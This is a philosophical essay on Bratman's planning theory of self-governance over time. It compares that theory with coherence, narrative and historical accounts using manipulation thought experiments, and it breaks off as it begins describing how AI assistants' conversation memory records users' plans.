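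Bratman has a reasonable answer to the example. The professor presumably values his life and his family, and he can act on those values without having foreseen the danger. By fleeing, he would govern himself at that time, even though his academic plans would end. The objection is stronger in cases where the person's sense of what counts as a reason changes too. Millgram mentions philosophers who leave the profession for reasons that their professional policies had excluded. Such a person may first notice that something is wrong because she is bored and frustrated, and Millgram thinks that responding intelligently to these signals is a form of self-government. For a while, her new policy will conflict with deeply ingrained old ones. She has to keep telling herself that the old policies are no longer hers, which is hard to reconcile with Bratman's requirement that no other policy undermine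 the one that speaks for her.

Bratman claims to describe only one form of self-governance, as Millgram acknowledges, so these cases do not refute his theory. They do reveal an important gap in it. The theory can account for how someone governed herself in her old career and later in her new one, but it accounts much less well for the months in between, when, on Millgram's view, she may have been most autonomous.

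### When a change of mind is autonomous

Suppose Leila resolves in September to practise the piano for four hours a day until a competition in June, but stops in February. Whether stopping counts as self-governance depends on why she stops.

If a doctor tells her that practising is damaging her hands, she has a new reason to stop, and continuing would be stubborn. If she has had a dull week and would rather go out, but expects to be sorry in June, she is in Nora's position. By continuing, she might govern herself both now and over the year, provided that she cares enough about doing so. Or the competition may have gradually stopped mattering to her, and she doesn't expect to regret leaving. If her concern for governing herself over time isn't strong enough to outweigh this, stopping is autonomous at the time. She doesn't govern herself through to June as a competitor, but she wouldn't have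 done so by continuing either, because she would have been acting against her own standpoint.

In February, Leila may be unable to tell whether she is tempted or has really changed her mind. Either can feel like finally seeing the matter clearly, and her forecast of regret may be wrong. If she expects to be content either way, comparing the party and toxin cases gives her little help. Bratman explains what would make a change of mind self-governed, but doesn't provide a method for recognising one.

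Hinchman's account is less demanding than Bratman's of people who change their minds. He thinks that the stability of an intention counts against failing to carry it out while one still has it, not against giving it up. For Bratman, an earlier plan can also affect whether a new evaluation lasts, because a person's concern for governing herself over time may shift her evaluation back in favor of the plan. How steady his account requires her to be in such cases therefore depends partly on how much she cares about governing herself over time.

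Candace Vogler complained that Bratman's earlier planning theory suits only the managerial classes. Millgram thinks this goes too far, because plans are useful in most niches, though not in the gaps between them. Bratman denies that his model requires "implausible rigidity". The model also does not favour long plans as such, because the plan itself sets the period that matters for self-governance. A woman who completes one six-month contract after another can govern herself throughout each one, as a surgeon can throughout her training.

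People who often revise their plans may count as more self-governing on this account than one would expect. As in the law student's case, only avoidable breaks in their plans count against them. Suppose Leila gives up the piano for teaching, and a year later gives up teaching for carpentry, each time because she finds that the work doesn't suit her. Continuing would have meant acting against her own standpoint. If a real plan to find work that suits her also guides what she tries and for how long, that plan connects those years. Carla, by contrast, had no such reasons for switching between nursing and carpentry.

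## Coherence and narrative as alternatives to plans

When people wonder whether an act was really someone's own, they are more likely to ask whether it fits with the rest of who she is, or whether they can tell a story in which it makes sense, than to ask about her plans. Philosophers have built accounts of autonomy and responsibility on both ideas. Several of these accounts refer to a person's past and future as freely as Bratman's does, but most of them depend only on her present state of mind.

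### Preferences that support one another

*Autonomy and Personal Integration* (2005) identifies an insight that Frankfurt and Watson share despite their disagreement, which is that an act is less autonomous, or perhaps not autonomous at all, if it comes from an attitude that conflicts with certain other attitudes. In *A coherence theory of autonomy*, Ekstrom (1993) makes coherence the test of autonomy.

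Laura Ekstrom uses "preference" to mean a desire that someone forms in trying to work out what is good, as that person sees it. The preferences a person has at a given time belong to her "character system". A preference is authorised, or the person's own, if it is consistent with her other preferences and they support one another. A person acts autonomously if and only if she acts from an authorised preference.

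Suppose Dan, a vet, prefers to spend his Saturdays at a free clinic. This fits his preferences for relieving pain and for being useful to neighbours who can't pay. He has also talked himself into thinking it good to prescribe whichever drugs earn him a commission. That preference clashes with his others, so he is not autonomous when he acts on it.

On Ekstrom's account, each preference gets its authority from its fit with the others, so none needs the approval of a higher one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes Bratman's theory as similar, and in this respect it is. But Ekstrom's character system contains only what a person prefers at the time, so hers is a time-slice account. If Carla and Ines have the same preferences this morning, how they spent the year makes no difference to their autonomy.

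Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed a related view in 1999, but about moral responsibility. As Matheson reports it, a belief or desire is well integrated to the extent that it is deep and no other deep belief or desire opposes it. The better integrated the attitudes behind an act, the more responsible the person is for it, whether or not she approves of those attitudes. Arpaly and Schroeder discuss Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* lists Arpaly and Schroeder among philosophers who think people can deserve praise for acting on what they truly care about, even if they have not endorsed it.

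Huck's case is a good reason not to adopt this view unchanged as a theory of autonomy. We can praise him for protecting Jim and still doubt that he governs himself, since he regards what he does as a failure.

Whether the view extends over time depends on what makes an attitude deep. If a desire is deep because it now resists change and affects much else in the person's mind, its depth is a feature of her present state. If it is deep because she has lived by it for years, her past matters too. Even then, a long-standing desire need not have the connections that plans have, as in the example of the twenty-year craving.

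### Ambivalence

Matheson, following David Shoemaker, objects that neither view can deal with ambivalence. He imagines having one preference to give to charity and another not to, so that he sometimes gives and sometimes doesn't. He could be responsible for doing either. But if owning a preference required Ekstrom's kind of coherence, at least one of them would not be his own, because the two are inconsistent.

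He also concludes that on Arpaly and Schroeder's view, someone with inconsistent desires about giving is not responsible for giving or for not giving. That conclusion seems too strong, because integration comes in degrees, and their view may imply only that such a person is less responsible. But even this weaker claim is hard to believe, because a man who visits his dying father despite a deep and long-standing grudge does not deserve less credit for the visit than a man who never had a grudge.

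These objections concern responsibility, and Matheson considers Ekstrom's theory only as a possible model for a theory of responsibility. Ekstrom could agree that an ambivalent donor deserves credit for giving but deny that he governs himself. Other philosophers have defended ambivalence in discussions of autonomy itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edwina Barvosa-Carter thinks much decision-making is inescapably ambivalent, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Marina Oshana makes a similar point about life in a racist society. Both are criticizing Frankfurt's later ideal of wholeheartedness, but their point also applies to Ekstrom's theory.

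Suppose Amina's parents come from different traditions. One has taught her that a daughter should live near her parents when they are old, and the other that she should make her own way in the world. On reflection she accepts both views. It would be odd to tell her that one of them isn't hers. Ekstrom could say that Amina has two character systems, one for each conception of the good, but Matheson finds this strange and implausible.

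A better reply is that Amina has a single conception of a good life, in which loyalty and independence both matter, and that each preference coheres with it even though she can't satisfy both. She would then act autonomously whether she stayed or left. This is plausible for a single decision, and Bratman says much the same about Sartre's young man. But if Amina stays this month, leaves the next and returns the month after without any new reason, her preferences may cohere equally well throughout, so this kind of account can't explain what has gone wrong.

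### Larry and the ideal narrator

Matheson proposes a broader kind of coherence. He holds that an agent owns a mental item, such as a desire or a mechanism, if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states. These states can include beliefs, memories, values, cares, plans and desires, and they must be positively related. A creature whose only desire is to turn on radios has no conflicts, but it isn't coherent, because its mind contains too little for that desire to fit with. Matheson offers ownership as a necessary condition of moral responsibility.

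Matheson doubts that anyone could fully analyse this kind of coherence into simpler relations, so he explains it through storytelling. An ideal narrator knows all of a person's actual psychological states. If the narrator could tell a sufficiently intelligible story about why the person acted, the act stems from psychological coherence. The story has to explain why the act makes sense given who she is now, how she believes she became that sort of person, and where the act fits into her plans. Matheson uses an ideal narrator rather than the agent herself because people are often mistaken about their own motives.

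In his main example, Larry agrees to go on stage with a hypnotist called the Great Garibaldi, believing that Garibaldi will cure his fear of clowns. Garibaldi knows that Larry plans to go to the bank the next day, and implants a few psychological states that will make him rob it. Larry meets Frankfurt's condition because he wants to be moved by his desire to rob the bank. He also meets a condition that Fischer and Ravizza propose, because the mechanism that produces the robbery is moderately responsive to reasons, yet he does not seem responsible for it.

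The narrator can say that Larry robbed the bank because he wanted to, and that he wanted to want to, but can't explain the robbery any further. Larry isn't the sort of person who robs banks. The robbery fits none of his memories, and he has no plans that follow from it. So he does not own the mental states that produced it. Matheson judges differently when Garibaldi only points out the attractions of another robbery to a habitual bank robber, because the desires that move that man were already part of his coherent psychology.

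This account handles ambivalence better than Ekstrom's because a story can contain opposing desires and still make sense. When Matheson describes himself giving money to a homeless man, the story includes the many times he walked past without giving. This time he had change in his pocket and the man had a dog, and Matheson grew up with dogs.

It is less clear how the account treats a real break with the past. Suppose a contented accountant gives up her job one morning to become a deckhand. Her story may look as thin as Larry's, but the narrator also has access to buried memories, and may find a childhood by the sea or years of staring at the harbour. If the narrator finds nothing like this, Matheson's condition implies that the decision isn't hers, which some people will find too harsh. He relies on an intuitive sense of when a story is coherent, which is unlikely to distinguish sharply between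 an eccentric decision and an alien one.

### A past that need not have happened

Matheson denies that his condition is historical, even though it involves a story about how someone came to be who she is, because the narrator uses the person's memories of her past, including false ones. If you don't serve a friend carrots because you wrongly remember him telling you that he dislikes them, the false memory explains your choice as well as a true one would. Matheson even allows for an "instant agent", a being who comes into existence with a complete adult psychology. The narrator could explain her first act by citing memories of things that never happened.

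The future also does not have to turn out as the story suggests. Matheson argues that someone who cares about a thing must be disposed to go on caring about it, but that an instant agent who existed for only a moment could still have cared during that moment. He compares responsible agents to cakes, which normally take time to make but which a god could create complete.

His account therefore refers to the past but doesn't depend on what actually happened. Carla misremembers her year as a steady one, so the narrator would explain her trip to today's lecture with the same story that explains Ines's. Matheson's condition, if adapted to autonomy, would give a time-slice account, though one that covers far more of a person's mind than Frankfurt's or Watson's. This is not a defect in an account of whether Larry owned the robbery, but it would be in an account of whether Carla governed her year.

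### Living up to a story

Other philosophers give narrative a more active role, guiding people while they act. Altshuler's *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality* presents narrative accounts as a response to two reductionist ideas: that personal identity consists of psychological states linked by continuity, and that an action is simply an event caused by beliefs and desires. Most narrativists are holists, who think that the parts of a life or an action get their structure from a larger whole.

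David Velleman has developed one of the best-known versions of this approach. In the introduction to *Self to Self* (Velleman 2020), he argues that a person's self-image is partly self-fulfilling. If someone thinks of himself as interested in jazz, that can help make him interested in it. His self-image also represents how his characteristics form a unified personality, and he has to be consistent with that personality to be true to himself.

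In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman discusses Velleman's example of a smoker who goes to a party imagining that he is a non-smoker. According to Velleman, people want to make sense of what they are doing. Since lighting a cigarette would make no sense for a non-smoker, the smoker has a motive not to light one.

But it is hard to see why the story is needed here. Hinchman raises this problem using the example of a toddler who piles up pillows and announces that he is building a fort to keep safe from the animals. If the boy only wants to fit the description "fort-builder" at each moment, he needs a series of descriptions, not a story. Likewise, the smoker only needs to think "I don't smoke" whenever someone offers him a cigarette.

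Hinchman finds a solution in Velleman's work on how stories make sense of events. A story leads its audience through a familiar sequence of emotions to a settled feeling about the whole, so nobody can understand it from one moment alone. The smoker has to respond emotionally to a story in which he is a non-smoker, and a severe craving can prevent this, much as a heavy lunch can prevent an actor from feeling his way into the part of a starving peasant. On Hinchman's own view, forming an intention is something like telling a story to a later self who will look back on the action, with the self who acts as a character in the story.

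A story like this covers a stretch of time, but a person can have all of it in mind at one moment. Hinchman's account depends on how the person expects or imagines she will later feel, whether or not she ever feels that way. A narrative account becomes cross-temporal only if it also requires her life to unfold in the right way. We then need to know what connects the episodes, and plans are an obvious candidate.

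### What plans add

Bratman starts with plans because nearly everything planning agents do intentionally already belongs to some planned activity. He therefore expects plans to be central to governing oneself over time.

A story can be intelligible even when nobody organised its events. A novelist could make excellent sense of Carla's year by describing her fear of being ordinary and her relief at each fresh start, even though Carla did not govern that year. Conversely, a couple who pay off a mortgage over twenty-five years may have carried out their plan perfectly without producing a story worth telling.

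A narrativist could reply that a story counts only if its central character sets out to do something and does it. But then the plan supplies the structure that matters. If the story must also have an emotional shape, the couple's story does not count, and it is hard to see why that should make them less self-governing.

Velleman distinguishes a self-image from a plan. A self-image is like a photograph with "This is me" written on the back. It shows the person as one among others, just as a picture of anyone else would. A plan represents the future from the point of view of the person who will act. Carla can picture herself in a nurse's uniform for years without deciding whether to apply, but once she plans to apply, she has to find the form and keep the deadline free.

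Amina's ambivalence shows the same advantage. If she decides to stay near her parents and turns down a job abroad, she has settled the question even though she values independence as much as before. An observer who knew only her preferences might not notice that she had decided anything. Matheson's narrator would notice, since Amina's plans are part of her psychology, but would treat the decision as just another part of the story, whereas Bratman can explain why it changes what she should do next.

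### What plans leave out

A person's plans can stay connected after the person has stopped caring about their purpose. Suppose Omar has promised himself to take over the family bakery. He learns the recipes, renews the lease and trains an assistant, each step following from the one before. But good reviews don't please him, and when an oven breaks down he feels a rush of hope. In Matheson's sense, caring about something partly means feeling good when it does well and bad when it does badly. By that standard Omar doesn't care about the bakery, and his feelings may be a better guide to where he stands than his plans.

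*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* goes further and argues that no procedure of rational reflection can make a person autonomous. It holds that her autonomous actions come from her substantive commitments, through a motive of care that connects her passing desires to what she values. Bratman's model can accommodate part of this, since Omar's standpoint includes his concerns as well as his plans. But the model then needs an account of those concerns, which the connections between plans don't provide.

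A person's picture of himself can also prevent a plan from becoming his own. Suppose a man leaves a treatment programme with weekly appointments and a place on an evening course. He still thinks of himself as an addict, so he follows the timetable as if it belonged to someone else. Velleman's claim that self-images are partly self-fulfilling suggests why such plans often won't last until the person's self-image changes. Bratman's norms of consistency and stability require the man to follow the timetable or give it up for a reason, but they don't explain why it feels foreign to him.

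Cares and stories can go wrong together, however. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, writes about psychiatric disorders in which emotional states produce severely self-destructive behaviour, and his subtitle names "the problem of tyrannical coherence". A woman's eating disorder, for example, may come to shape what she values, how she remembers her childhood and what she hopes for. An ideal narrator could then easily explain why she skipped lunch. Appealing to her plans does not obviously solve the problem, because she may have kept careful, consistent rules about food for ten years.

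## What continuity of plans shows about implanted attitudes

An eating disorder can produce plans that are well connected over time, as when someone keeps strict rules about food for ten years. Perhaps a manipulator can produce such plans too. Bratman discussed manipulation with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in a 2000 exchange about moral responsibility, and their examples are a good test of what continuity of plans can show.

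### Mary and Judith

Bratman, as Fischer and Ravizza quote him, thought that manipulation cases defeat only a "mere time-slice mesh". The neurosurgeon in his example may have produced a responsible agent, because the desires she implants would give way to good reasons.

That condition is less cross-temporal than it sounds. Whether desires would give way to good reasons depends on a disposition, which Bratman's patient has as soon as he wakes up. Another patient in the same state that morning would have it too. Bratman requires connections that have held over a period only in his later model of self-governance.

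Fischer and Ravizza answer with the case of Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her a hierarchy of desires that opposes that right. She would change her mind again if she recognised a good reason to, but she doesn't see one. They hold that she is not responsible for acting on her new view because she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism behind it. She may do so later. They admit that intuitions about such cases are "protean and unstable", and that it is hard to specify the sense in which Mary's choice isn't hers.

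Bratman suspected that whether a person is responsible when her ends are implanted depends on what reasons are. If all her reasons come from her own ends, the fact that the implanted ends respond to reasons is not very reassuring, since the surgeon has also tampered with the source of those reasons. If reasons are independent of her ends, responding to them is more impressive and may be enough for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza disagree. They think that even if reasons are objective, it matters how a person came to be connected to them.

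Judith has been peaceful all her life. Scientists implant in her a strong but resistible urge to be violent, and she hits a friend she has met for coffee. Bratman calls this "culpable irresponsibility", which Fischer and Ravizza find too severe. They grant that Judith would have held back if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, but nothing like that was at stake. They contrast her with Fred, an agoraphobic in Mele's example who hasn't left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. They hold Fred responsible for staying at home, though perhaps not blameworthy, partly because his phobia developed in a way that makes the mechanism behind it his own.

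As with the psychological twins, origin and continuity vary together in these examples. Mary's new view and Judith's urge come from outside and break with everything before them, while Fred's phobia developed within him and has shaped his life for a decade. Someone who judges Fred differently from Judith could be responding to the difference in origin or the difference in continuity.

### From responsibility to autonomy

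Bratman's point about a time-slice mesh also applies to autonomy, as does his remark about the surgeon. The surgeon has wronged her patient, but that alone doesn't settle whether the patient can now govern himself.

The dispute about Judith mostly disappears. Bratman blames her for giving in to an urge that she could have resisted. But on his own view, someone who gives in to an urge against everything she stands for isn't governing herself. Both sides could therefore agree that Judith lacks autonomy and disagree only about blame. If the scientists also gave her violent values, her case would be like Mary's.

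"Taking responsibility" needs more adjustment, because for Fischer and Ravizza it includes seeing oneself as a fair target of praise and blame. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) describes Phil, a kind man who has concluded on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target. Phil often spends his weekends helping to build houses for a charity, and it would be strange to deny that he governs how he spends them. For autonomy, the counterpart of taking responsibility would be for Mary to make the implanted view part of her standpoint by building plans on it and finding out how it fits with her other concerns. That takes time, so continuity could matter even if the origin of the view does not.

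### Four ways to change Mary's mind

We can separate continuity from origin by imagining four versions of Mary's story. In each, she has worked for ten years to keep an abortion clinic open, and at the start of January she plans to do so for another year. By the next New Year's Day, she firmly opposes abortion.

- **Clashing implant.** Mary works for the clinic all year. On New Year's Eve a surgeon secretly implants the new view, and she wakes up with a diary full of meetings for a cause she now rejects.
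- **Matching implant.** The surgeon operates on the same night but also replaces her plans and memories. She wakes up intending to run a campaign to close the clinic, and seems to remember preparing it for years.
- **Year of steers.** Once a week, the surgeon secretly uses a device in her brain to alter slightly how important something seems to her. In March she hands her speeches over to a colleague. In June she moves to the clinic's adoption service, in September she leaves to work for an adoption charity, and in December she joins the campaign against the clinic. Each plan fits the one before, and no week's change surprises her.
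- **Conversion.** Nobody interferes with Mary. She works for the clinic all year and has an overwhelming religious experience on New Year's Eve. She too wakes up with a diary full of meetings for a cause she now rejects.

The table covers the case in which, after New Year's Day, she cancels any old commitments and campaigns steadily against the clinic, and nobody interferes with her again.

| | Time-slice account, on New Year's Day | Cross-temporal account, over the year before | Cross-temporal account, over the year after | Historical account, on New Year's Day |
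| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clashing implant | Autonomous if only her desires and values count, less clearly so if her old plans count too | Her plans break off on the last night | She can govern herself | Not autonomous |
| Matching implant | Autonomous | Her plans break off on the last night | She can govern herself, though she is wrong about when her campaign began | Not autonomous |
| Year of steers | Autonomous | Her plans stay connected | She can govern herself | Not autonomous if the steers bypassed her judgement |
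| Conversion | Same as for the clashing implant | Her plans break off on the last night | She can govern herself | Depends on whether the experience bypassed her judgement |

On a time-slice account, Mary has a stronger claim to autonomy the more thorough the surgeon is. In a passage that Mele quotes, Frankfurt later required a person's attitudes to be fairly well integrated into the rest of her psychology. A surgeon can achieve this integration by replacing Mary's old plans, but might fail by leaving them in place. A cross-temporal theorist avoids this result, because false memories of preparing a campaign don't connect Mary's plans with anything she did.

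But the same theorist has to treat the clashing implant and the conversion alike. This doesn't criticize the convert, because on Bratman's model a break in someone's plans counts against her only if she could have avoided it without acting against her current standpoint, and after New Year's Eve neither woman could. Neither governed her work for the clinic to its end, though both can go on to govern something else. But many people will feel that the convert's new view belongs to her in a way that the implanted view doesn't belong to the surgeon's patient. If they are right, an attitude can have an acceptable origin without continuity.

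The year of steers shows that continuity of plans isn't sufficient either. One might object that the steers break the connections between Mary's plans, which should lead to one another through her own thinking. But suppose Helen goes through the same weekly shifts because of passing moods, tired evenings and scraps of conversation whose effects she never notices. Her attitudes match Mary's all year, and her plans lead to one another in the same way. A cross-temporal theorist has to conclude that the two are equally autonomous. If both governed their year, the surgeon's work makes no difference. If neither did, very few people govern their years, because most people's views drift a little in this way.

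### Where the interval begins

A cross-temporal theorist who starts from New Year's Day has little reason to distinguish the four Marys, because they go on to spend much the same year. But if the theorist starts a year earlier, only the steered Mary has kept her plans connected. On this account, the victim of the longest manipulation is then the most autonomous, and the convert is no more autonomous than the patients whom the surgeon altered overnight.

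We therefore need a principled way to choose the period. Bratman's answer is that a person's plan determines it. This works well for the clashing implant and the conversion, because the campaign against the clinic is a new activity that begins on New Year's Day. With the matching implant, however, Mary's plan refers back to years of preparation, so the activity she thinks she is engaged in began long before the operation, and the connections it requires don't exist. Strangely, she would have had a better claim to self-governance if the surgeon had left out the false memories. This is less odd than it seems, because by the following December she has a year of real campaigning behind her, and we can say that she governed that year, though not the longer project she believes in.

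The steered Mary is a harder case. Perhaps no single plan covers her year, and she governed several short projects in turn. But suppose she had an overall plan throughout the year to help women with unplanned pregnancies. Her moves from clinic to adoption charity to opposing campaign then look like the law student's move from criminal law to tort, made because she came to see better reasons for it. Bratman's model can't distinguish her from someone who reconsidered how best to pursue an aim and changed her mind on her own.

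Historical theorists don't have this difficulty, because the period they consider always includes the moment when the person acquired the attitude. They must instead decide when the way she acquired it should stop counting against her autonomy. Weimer takes from Richard Arneson a distinction between two methods of measuring autonomy. On the "global" method, an attitude that someone developed autonomously stays autonomous for as long as she has it. On the "aggregative" method, which Weimer prefers, she must also be maintaining it autonomously now. On either method, an implanted attitude cannot become autonomous later unless the person can somehow develop it afresh. This result is easy to accept on New Year's Day but much harder to accept thirty years later, when Mary has defended her view against many critics and raised her children by it.

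### Whether a longer period only postpones the problem

A historical theorist can turn Nozick's complaint about sequences of distributions against the planning account. Just as a time-slice theorist has no objection to a surgeon who installs attitudes that fit together, a cross-temporal theorist has no objection to one who installs a series of attitudes that fit together from week to week. On this view, considering a longer period only means that the surgeon has to keep installing attitudes for longer.

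This is right about the year of steers but not about a surgeon who operates once. He can make Mary's attitudes fit together in one night, but the connections across a year of activity have to come from what she does afterwards. She hires an office, argues with old friends, loses a vote at the council and changes her approach. In doing so she learns what her new view commits her to, and may find that she can't live with it. Bratman's original requirement matters here because the year is a real test only if her view would give way to good reasons.

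Weimer gives a reason to doubt that the test would be fair. David Shoemaker suggested that victims of mind control lack autonomy because they cannot reflect critically on their implanted attitudes. Weimer replies that a manipulator need not remove this ability. The manipulator could instead make the implanted values so central that the victim uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom evaluates them by any other standard. If the surgeon did this to Mary, a year of reflection would mostly bring the rest of her life into line with the implanted values.

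But this also describes many ordinary upbringings. A woman from a devout family may judge her friendships and career by her faith for decades without ever reassessing her faith in light of them. If that doesn't deprive her of autonomy, then the central position of Mary's values isn't enough to deprive Mary of hers. A historical theorist can answer that the surgeon bypassed a capacity for judgement that Mary already had, while the parents influenced a child who had not yet developed one. That may be right, but this difference lies in how the two women acquired their values, and nothing that happens in the following year could establish it.

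### History as a matter of degree

Taylor Cyr's theory of responsibility lies between these positions. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* starts from another of Mele's cases. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth values many other things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who implant Ann's values in Beth and erase the competing ones. Beth then stays late at the office to review a manuscript.

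Historical theorists typically deny that Beth is responsible for staying. Theorists who give time-slice accounts of responsibility, whom Cyr calls standard structuralists, hold that Beth is as responsible as Ann. Vargas, for instance, accepts this even if manipulators make Beth evil for just one day. Cyr thinks that Beth is responsible, but less so than Ann. On his "history-sensitive structuralism", a person's history can reduce her responsibility for an act but cannot by itself remove it.

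Cyr's explanation appeals to constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is. He holds that responsibility increases with control and that luck reduces control. Beth had no control over the values that keep her at the office, so she has less control over staying there than she would if she had shaped them herself. She can reduce this luck over time as everyone else does, by reflecting on her values, changing some and endorsing others.

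Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, gives the argument for holding Beth responsible at all. Anyone who is ever responsible must have a first act for which she is responsible, and she must do it from a character she was not responsible for shaping. Cyr finds no relevant difference between a child doing that first act and Beth acting after the brainwashing. So if the child can be responsible, Beth can be too.

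Mele replies that small children have had some control over their values, because they have learned from the results of their actions, even if this isn't enough for responsibility. Cyr doubts that such slight control can make the difference. He compares Tony, an ordinary little boy, with Anton, who is exactly like Tony except that manipulators have just given him Tony's values. On Mele's view, as Cyr understands it, Tony is responsible for what he does next and Anton is not. Cyr thinks both are, since neither is responsible for having the values he acts on.

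Cyr's view suits the conversion well. He discusses a despicable man who suddenly "sees the light" and does a good deed. Cyr agrees with Marcela Herdova that such transformations are relevantly like manipulation. He thinks the convert deserves some credit, but less than someone who had worked on his character. Applied to autonomy, this would mean that the clashing implant and the conversion each leave Mary somewhat less autonomous than she was. That is better than having to say that she fully governs herself in both cases or in neither, though it won't satisfy people who think the surgeon's involvement makes the two cases different.

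It suits the year of steers even better. Mele also describes Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. Carl has a couple of medium-strength urges a day and usually resists them. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more such urge, and he eats a snack. Mele finds it plausible that Carl is responsible, and Cyr agrees. But Cyr points out that we could construct a series of cases between Carl and Beth in which the manipulation gradually becomes more effective. Mele seems to need a point at which responsibility disappears, while on Cyr's view it decreases gradually. Each of Mary's weekly steers is about as slight as Carl's message, but fifty of them overturn a conviction of ten years. If autonomy comes in degrees, we can hold that each steer reduced her autonomy a little, and we don't have to identify a week in which she lost it.

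There are two difficulties in applying Cyr's view to autonomy. First, he can appeal to the widely shared idea that people deserve less blame for what they do if they had less control over how they became the way they are. But it is not obvious that such people also govern themselves less, and ahistorical theorists of autonomy deny that they do. Second, when applied to autonomy, his view would be historical despite its name, since Victor would begin his year in the violin workshop less autonomous than Tom and only gradually catch up.

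The planning account can help explain how an agent becomes responsible over time for acting on implanted values. Mele agrees that Beth can become responsible in this way. In his continuation of her story, a year has passed and she has come to embrace her new values because they support what she always valued most, which the brainwashers had left alone. Cyr asks why this could not happen immediately, though he allows that a year's experience might be crucial. A planning theorist can explain why it would be. On the first morning, Beth can approve of her new values, but she has not yet carried out any projects with them or discovered how they fit with the values she kept.

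### Requiring a past or ruling one out

Like Vargas, Mele calls a historical requirement for responsibility positive if the agent must have a certain kind of past, and negative if she must only lack a certain kind. As he uses the terms, any positive requirement implies that nobody could be responsible for the first thing she ever did.

Mele avoids positive requirements because of imaginary beings that have no past. Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult, with beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can shed. Mele is not sure such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees no reason to deny that she could be responsible from her first moment. "Minutelings" are cloned bodies that grow up unconscious. Technicians then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories, and it lives for at most a minute. Mele takes no side on whether a minuteling can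 be responsible for a decision, but a positive requirement might commit him to saying that it can't.

His own requirement is negative. He argues that an agent is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years before the manipulation, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The agent was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the agent did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values and made the act attractive.
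4. As a result, the agent either can't bring himself to do anything else, or could do so only because of values that the manipulators gave him and that are radically unlike his old ones.

Both overnight implants could meet these conditions, if the surgeon is thorough enough. The conversion doesn't meet them, because nobody manipulated Mary, and neither does the year of steers, because her values didn't change suddenly. Mele can still deny that the steered Mary is responsible, since he offers the conditions only as sufficient for a lack of responsibility. He judges a manipulated little boy not responsible even though the boy doesn't meet them. Still, the most carefully worded requirement on the historical side includes the word "suddenly", and Mele's clearest examples of manipulation involve a break with the past as well as an objectionable source.

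Michael McKenna has defended ahistorical theories of responsibility and officially remains undecided, but he has also developed a modest historical theory with a positive requirement. Roughly, to be responsible for acting on values she can't shed, a person must have had the opportunity to assess, endorse and sustain them without interference that bypassed her ability to do so. On New Year's Day, neither of the surgeon's overnight patients has had this opportunity, and the convert may not have had it either. The steered Mary has had a year to think, but with interference every week. Twelve months later, all four may have had this opportunity. So McKenna's requirement, unlike Weimer's, allows the effect of a bad origin to wear off.

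Other theorists combine the approaches differently. McKenna has suggested that when small children first become responsible, it doesn't matter how they got their values, only whether the values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. Ishtiyaque Haji holds that a responsible agent need not have a past, but if she has one, it must be of a certain kind. Mele points out that both views are compatible with his negative requirement.

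The planning account of autonomy has its own positive requirement. Athena might govern herself when she makes her first decision, but that evening she hasn't yet lived long enough to have governed herself over a year. This requirement concerns what happens after a person has her attitudes, so it is compatible with a negative requirement about how she got them but doesn't include one.

### What a negative requirement would cost

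Suppose we add a condition to Bratman's model that a person does not govern herself over a period if the attitudes guiding her plans arose in a way that bypassed her judgement. The steered Mary would then not count as self-governing. But the model would no longer be ahistorical, since Tom and Victor would no longer be equally autonomous. Bratman is looking for a kind of psychological functioning over time that ensures a planning agent's self-governance. With the added condition, connections between plans would still be necessary for this kind of self-governance but would no longer ensure it.

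The addition is also too strong. If Victor is still making violins in twenty years, it would be hard to believe that he has never governed his working life. We could borrow from McKenna and let the requirement lapse once the person has had a fair opportunity to assess the attitude while living with it. Victor and the surgeon's overnight patients would then become autonomous at some point in the following year, provided that their implanted attitudes are open to challenge from their other concerns. The steered Mary would not have a fair opportunity until the steering stopped. In this form the requirement changes the planning account fairly little. Bratman's treatment of Ulysses, shuffling and temptation would be unaffected, because nobody in those cases has implanted an attitude.

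It is harder to decide which causes the requirement should cover. Moods can bypass someone's judgement as easily as a surgeon can, and perhaps a religious experience can too. If the requirement covers every cause that bypasses judgement, Helen and the convert fail it along with the steered Mary. If it covers only manipulation by other people, we need to explain why such manipulation matters more than moods or brain tumours.

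For autonomy, as opposed to responsibility, the idea of a plan provides a fairly natural explanation. Helen's moods happened to push her in one direction, but nobody was trying to get her there. The surgeon had a plan for Mary's year. If she had resisted one week's change, he would have tried another the next week. Her own plans were connected, but they ended where they did because his plan organised the whole series. To that extent he governed her year, even though she carried out each step willingly.

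A planning theorist who accepts this has to look beyond Mary's own psychology, since Mary and Helen have the same attitudes, connected in the same way. But the theorist does not have to treat the origin of every attitude as relevant. If a surgeon operates once and then leaves Mary alone, his plans do not organise her following year, and this objection gives us no reason to deny that Mary governs that year herself.

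## What assistants with memory store and how well they register change

Ines and Carla are in the same state of mind this morning, so to tell them apart we need to know how each of them spent the year. An AI assistant that had helped both women every week might have some of that information, depending on what its conversation memory (a stored record or summary of earlier conversations) contains and what happens to that record when a plan changes.

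### How a remark becomes a memory

Talking to an assistant doesn't normally change the language model that writes its replies. The model works from the text it receives, so it can use what Ines said last month only if that text includes it. Conversation memory is a separate system that saves text about a user and later adds some of it to the model's input.

Suppose Ines asks for help with a chemistry problem in January and mentions that she is taking her nursing exams in June. Her remark can affect a conversation in March if the system does roughly the following:

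1. It picks out the remark as worth keeping, either because Ines asks it to or without any request.
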